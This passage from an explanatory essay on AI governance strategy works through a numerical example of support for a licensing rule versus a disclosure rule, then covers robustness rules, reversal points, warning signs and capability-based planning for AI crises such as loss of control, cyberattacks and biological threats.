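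9 × 2 − 11 × 2 + 6 × 1 = +2.

In another future, B's power stays the same but C's position moves from +1 to −1, perhaps because C suspects that the licence would lock in A's lead. Support then falls to −4. If both changes happen, it falls to −10.

| Future | Influence of A, B and C | Support for the licence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7, 6, 6 | +8 |
| B pulls ahead | 9, 11, 6 | +2 |
| C turns hostile | 7, 6, 6 | −4 |
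| Both | 9, 11, 6 | −10 |

C's change of mind lowers support for the licence by 12 points, twice as much as B's added power does. Even if B's direct influence on both governments rose to 4, the highest score, support would fall only to zero. A planner who spent the whole budget on B's technical lead would therefore be tracking the less important change.

These totals include pressure that passes through an opponent. If analysts exclude those routes, support falls from +11 to +3 when B pulls ahead, which still leaves more influence for the licence than against it.

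### Support and effectiveness

A could propose something weaker, such as requiring B to disclose its safety tests and let outside evaluators work inside the company. A's and B's positions on this are both +1, and C's is 0, or −1 if C turns hostile.

| Future | Licence | Disclosure with resident evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +8 | +13 |
| B pulls ahead | +2 | +20 |
| C turns hostile | −4 | +7 |
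| Both | −10 | +14 |

Disclosure has more support in every future, but support doesn't measure how well a proposal would work. B may accept disclosure because it is a small burden and leaves B free to train whatever it likes. Support is highest when B is most powerful, which may be when A most needs a rule that B would oppose. A planner who always chose the proposal with the highest total would tend to pick the one that restricts the strongest actor least.

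Katzke suggests two ways to judge what a strategy would achieve. The first uses threat models, which describe a catastrophe and the steps leading directly to it. Planners ask which step in each model the policy would block. If the threat is that B trains a dangerous system in secret, disclosure might expose the project, but only the licence would let A stop it.

He sees several difficulties with threat models. Researchers disagree about which ones are both plausible and severe enough to threaten humanity's future. Smaller harms can also indirectly raise or lower that larger risk. AI-generated misinformation might weaken society's ability to respond to other dangers, while a serious accident might frighten governments into acting. The strategy that most reduces the risk from AI may not be the best overall, since AI might also help people deal with other threats.

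The second way uses theories of victory, which describe how the world avoids catastrophe. Katzke thinks these may be more useful because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than a strategy that avoids many. He proposes that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. By sustainable he means that the risk should keep falling instead of settling at a low level. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century:

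1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the annual risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the cumulative risk would never rise much above 18%. Katzke accepts that the most sustainable plan may be too hard to achieve at first, and that an easier one could gain time. Disclosure might be such a plan if A uses the time to prepare something stronger.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), which Katzke co-wrote, applies this kind of reasoning to three broad strategies. It favours cooperative development if advanced AI is further away and easy to align with human goals. Seeking a strategic advantage is inherently the most dangerous strategy, but it becomes more attractive if time is short or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if states are unlikely to cooperate. A global moratorium is the least practicable, but it may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely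 short. Governments must choose before they know which of these conditions holds. They should not simply pick the strategy that fits the most likely conditions, because wrongly assuming that alignment is easy could do far more damage than wrongly assuming that it is hard.

Planners also need to decide what they mean by a robust policy. Suppose the licence would prevent 60% of the expected harm and disclosure 20%, and that A can adopt a policy in any future where its support total is positive, although in reality a positive total does not guarantee adoption. The licence then prevents 60% of the expected harm in two of the four futures and none in the other two, while disclosure prevents 20% in all four.

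If A wants the best result in the worst case, it should choose disclosure, which never does worse than 20%. A could instead minimise its largest regret, meaning how far a choice falls short of the best available one in the future that occurs. The licence's largest regret is 20 points, in the futures where A cannot adopt it. Disclosure's is 40 points, in the futures where A could have had the licence, so the licence is the better choice by this rule. Both rules are reasonable, so anyone who calls a policy robust should say which one they used.

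A may be able to use both policies, introducing disclosure now and adding the licence while C still supports it. If the two policies do not interfere with each other, this prevents at least 60% of the harm in the first two futures and at least 20% in the others, which is as good as the better single policy in every case. Like the water agency's revised plan, the combined plan works only if A notices in time which future it is in.

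### Reversal points and warning signs

A reversal point is the rating at which a verdict changes. To find one, planners keep the other ratings fixed and work out where the total reaches zero. If C's position is *c* and nothing else changes, support for the licence is

7 × 2 − 6 × 2 + 6*c* = 2 + 6*c*,

which reaches zero when *c* is −⅓. The licence therefore still has positive support if C becomes neutral, but not if C becomes mildly hostile. The same calculation for each actor gives the first whole score at which support turns negative.

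| Actor | Position today | Reversal with no other change | Reversal if B pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| B | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0 |

At present, one actor's rating has to change by two points to reverse the verdict. Once B pulls ahead, a one-point change in any actor's rating is enough. B's lead alone does not defeat the licence, but it removes most of the room for error in the other ratings.

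Finding reversal points means changing one rating at a time, but a small version of RAND's search can vary the ratings together. If each actor's position can take three values (from +1 to +3 for A, −3 to −1 for B, and −1 to +1 for C), and B either pulls ahead or does not, there are 54 futures. Support for the licence is negative in 26 of them.

| Factor | Futures with negative support |
|---|---|
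| A's position: +1, +2, +3 | 14, 8 and 4 of 18 |
| B's position: −3, −2, −1 | 14, 9 and 3 of 18 |
| C's position: −1, 0, +1 | 13, 9 and 4 of 18 |
| B's power: no change, pulls ahead | 10 and 16 of 27 |

The search shows that A's own commitment matters about as much as C's goodwill. The four original futures could not show this because A's position was the same in all of them. If A's support weakens to +1 and B's opposition stays at −2 or hardens, the licence has negative support in 11 of 12 futures. The exception is where B's opposition stays at −2, B's power does not grow and C remains in favour. An election or a new minister could easily cause A's government to lose interest, though its planners may find it awkward to list this as a main threat to their own government's policy.

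A reversal point becomes useful once planners link it to something they can observe. Signs that C is moving from +1 to 0 might include its officials no longer attending technical talks or its ministers calling the licence a trick to hold their country back. For A, the warning sign might be a cut to the licensing office's budget. Planners should also agree in advance who decides that a sign has appeared and what happens next. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that disputes over whether someone has crossed a threshold can prevent action.

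The sign also has to come early enough to act on. If A needs a year to prepare an alternative, three months' notice that C will reject the licence is of little use. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They also recommend matching the evidence to the decision. For example, changes in what AI can do should prompt a review of security measures, while help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs.

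Some warnings will be false. Suppose C has a 20% chance of turning hostile this year, and that its officials would skip the talks 80% of the time if it did and 20% of the time if it did not. If they skip the talks, the chance that C is turning hostile is still only 50%. A should therefore start with a small step, such as calling C's foreign ministry, and should not abandon the licence on this evidence alone.

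### When the policy changes the map

A policy can itself change the actors' power and goals, which so far have changed for unrelated reasons. If resident evaluators tell A more about B's work, A's direct influence on B might rise from 3 to 4. That would bring A's influence total to 8 and raise support for the licence from +8 to +10. On these numbers, introducing disclosure first would make the licence slightly easier to pass.

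But C might also learn from the evaluators' reports how far behind it is. If this turned C hostile, support for the licence would fall to −2 despite A's added influence. A could reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive findings confidential, or by sharing safety results with C but not capability measurements.

Actors may also respond before a policy takes effect. B could move some of its training abroad in response to the licence bill. If that reduced A's direct influence on B from 3 to 1, support for the licence would fall from +8 to +3. Sarma and colleagues note that compliance costs can favour rich incumbents over start-ups, so the licence could also strengthen the company it is meant to restrain. Planners should therefore redraw the map as it might look a year after the policy begins and run the test again.

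The same applies to a licence added to one of the British scenarios, which leave out UK policy and reactions to it. Participants playing the developers and other governments could supply those reactions, including some the team had not expected.

### Planning for capabilities

A licensing requirement with strong support can still fail if the government cannot find or stop unlicensed training runs. In capability-based planning, planners look for such gaps by considering many possible crises, listing what a government would need to be able to do in each, and preparing first for the needs that recur. Defence and emergency agencies already use this method, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) applies it to AI.

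Its researchers think it is unwise to prepare for only one expected crisis. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. Planning for several crises has a similar problem if most of them are of one kind. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the US once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat.

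To avoid this, the researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and accidents, and cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the outcome and whether AI acted without human approval. They then looked for a crisis to fit each of the eight possible combinations. This produced a library of 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

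They then listed 65 government capabilities, each a combination of an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, a rater judges whether each capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores its likely effectiveness and how much harm it might cause. Different governments can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious one might count only capabilities with few side effects, while another might count only those that would change the outcome of the crisis.

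The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and each received at most two ratings, all from the research team. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If this holds for the full list, governments could start on both without first agreeing how much risk to accept. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that would be decisive. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed systems.

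Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each were 90% likely to be ready, independently of the others, there would be only a 28% chance that all 12 were ready. A government that improved them one by one might therefore see little benefit until it had nearly finished.

The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. Two loss-of-control crises could therefore differ as much in the responses they require as a loss-of-control crisis and a cyberattack. The researchers conclude that planners should pay more attention to features of a threat such as intent and autonomy than to its class. However, they chose the scenarios in each class to differ as much as possible, which would by itself increase the variation within classes. A fairer test would use crises that other people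 had collected for a different purpose.

The researchers fault *AI Scenarios 2030* for not identifying the capabilities a government needs, though they accept that exploring possible worlds, as the scenarios do, may be a necessary first step. They also consider Britain's risk register too narrow, because it requires an estimate of likelihood, looks only a short way ahead and treats AI as a long-term pressure instead of a possible sudden crisis. Their own library of crises fits Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, in which only 14% of the crises could occur, so a government that expects slow progress would get less from it.

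The researchers weight all scenarios equally because different weights would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. But they acknowledge that equal weighting is also a choice, since adding five more cyberattacks to the library would make defences against cyberattacks look more important. They also don't say when a government should start paying for each capability. Reversal points could help decide this. For example, if the licence would lose its support once B pulled ahead and C became neutral, weakening support from C is a reason to start building the capacity to contain B's models without a licence.
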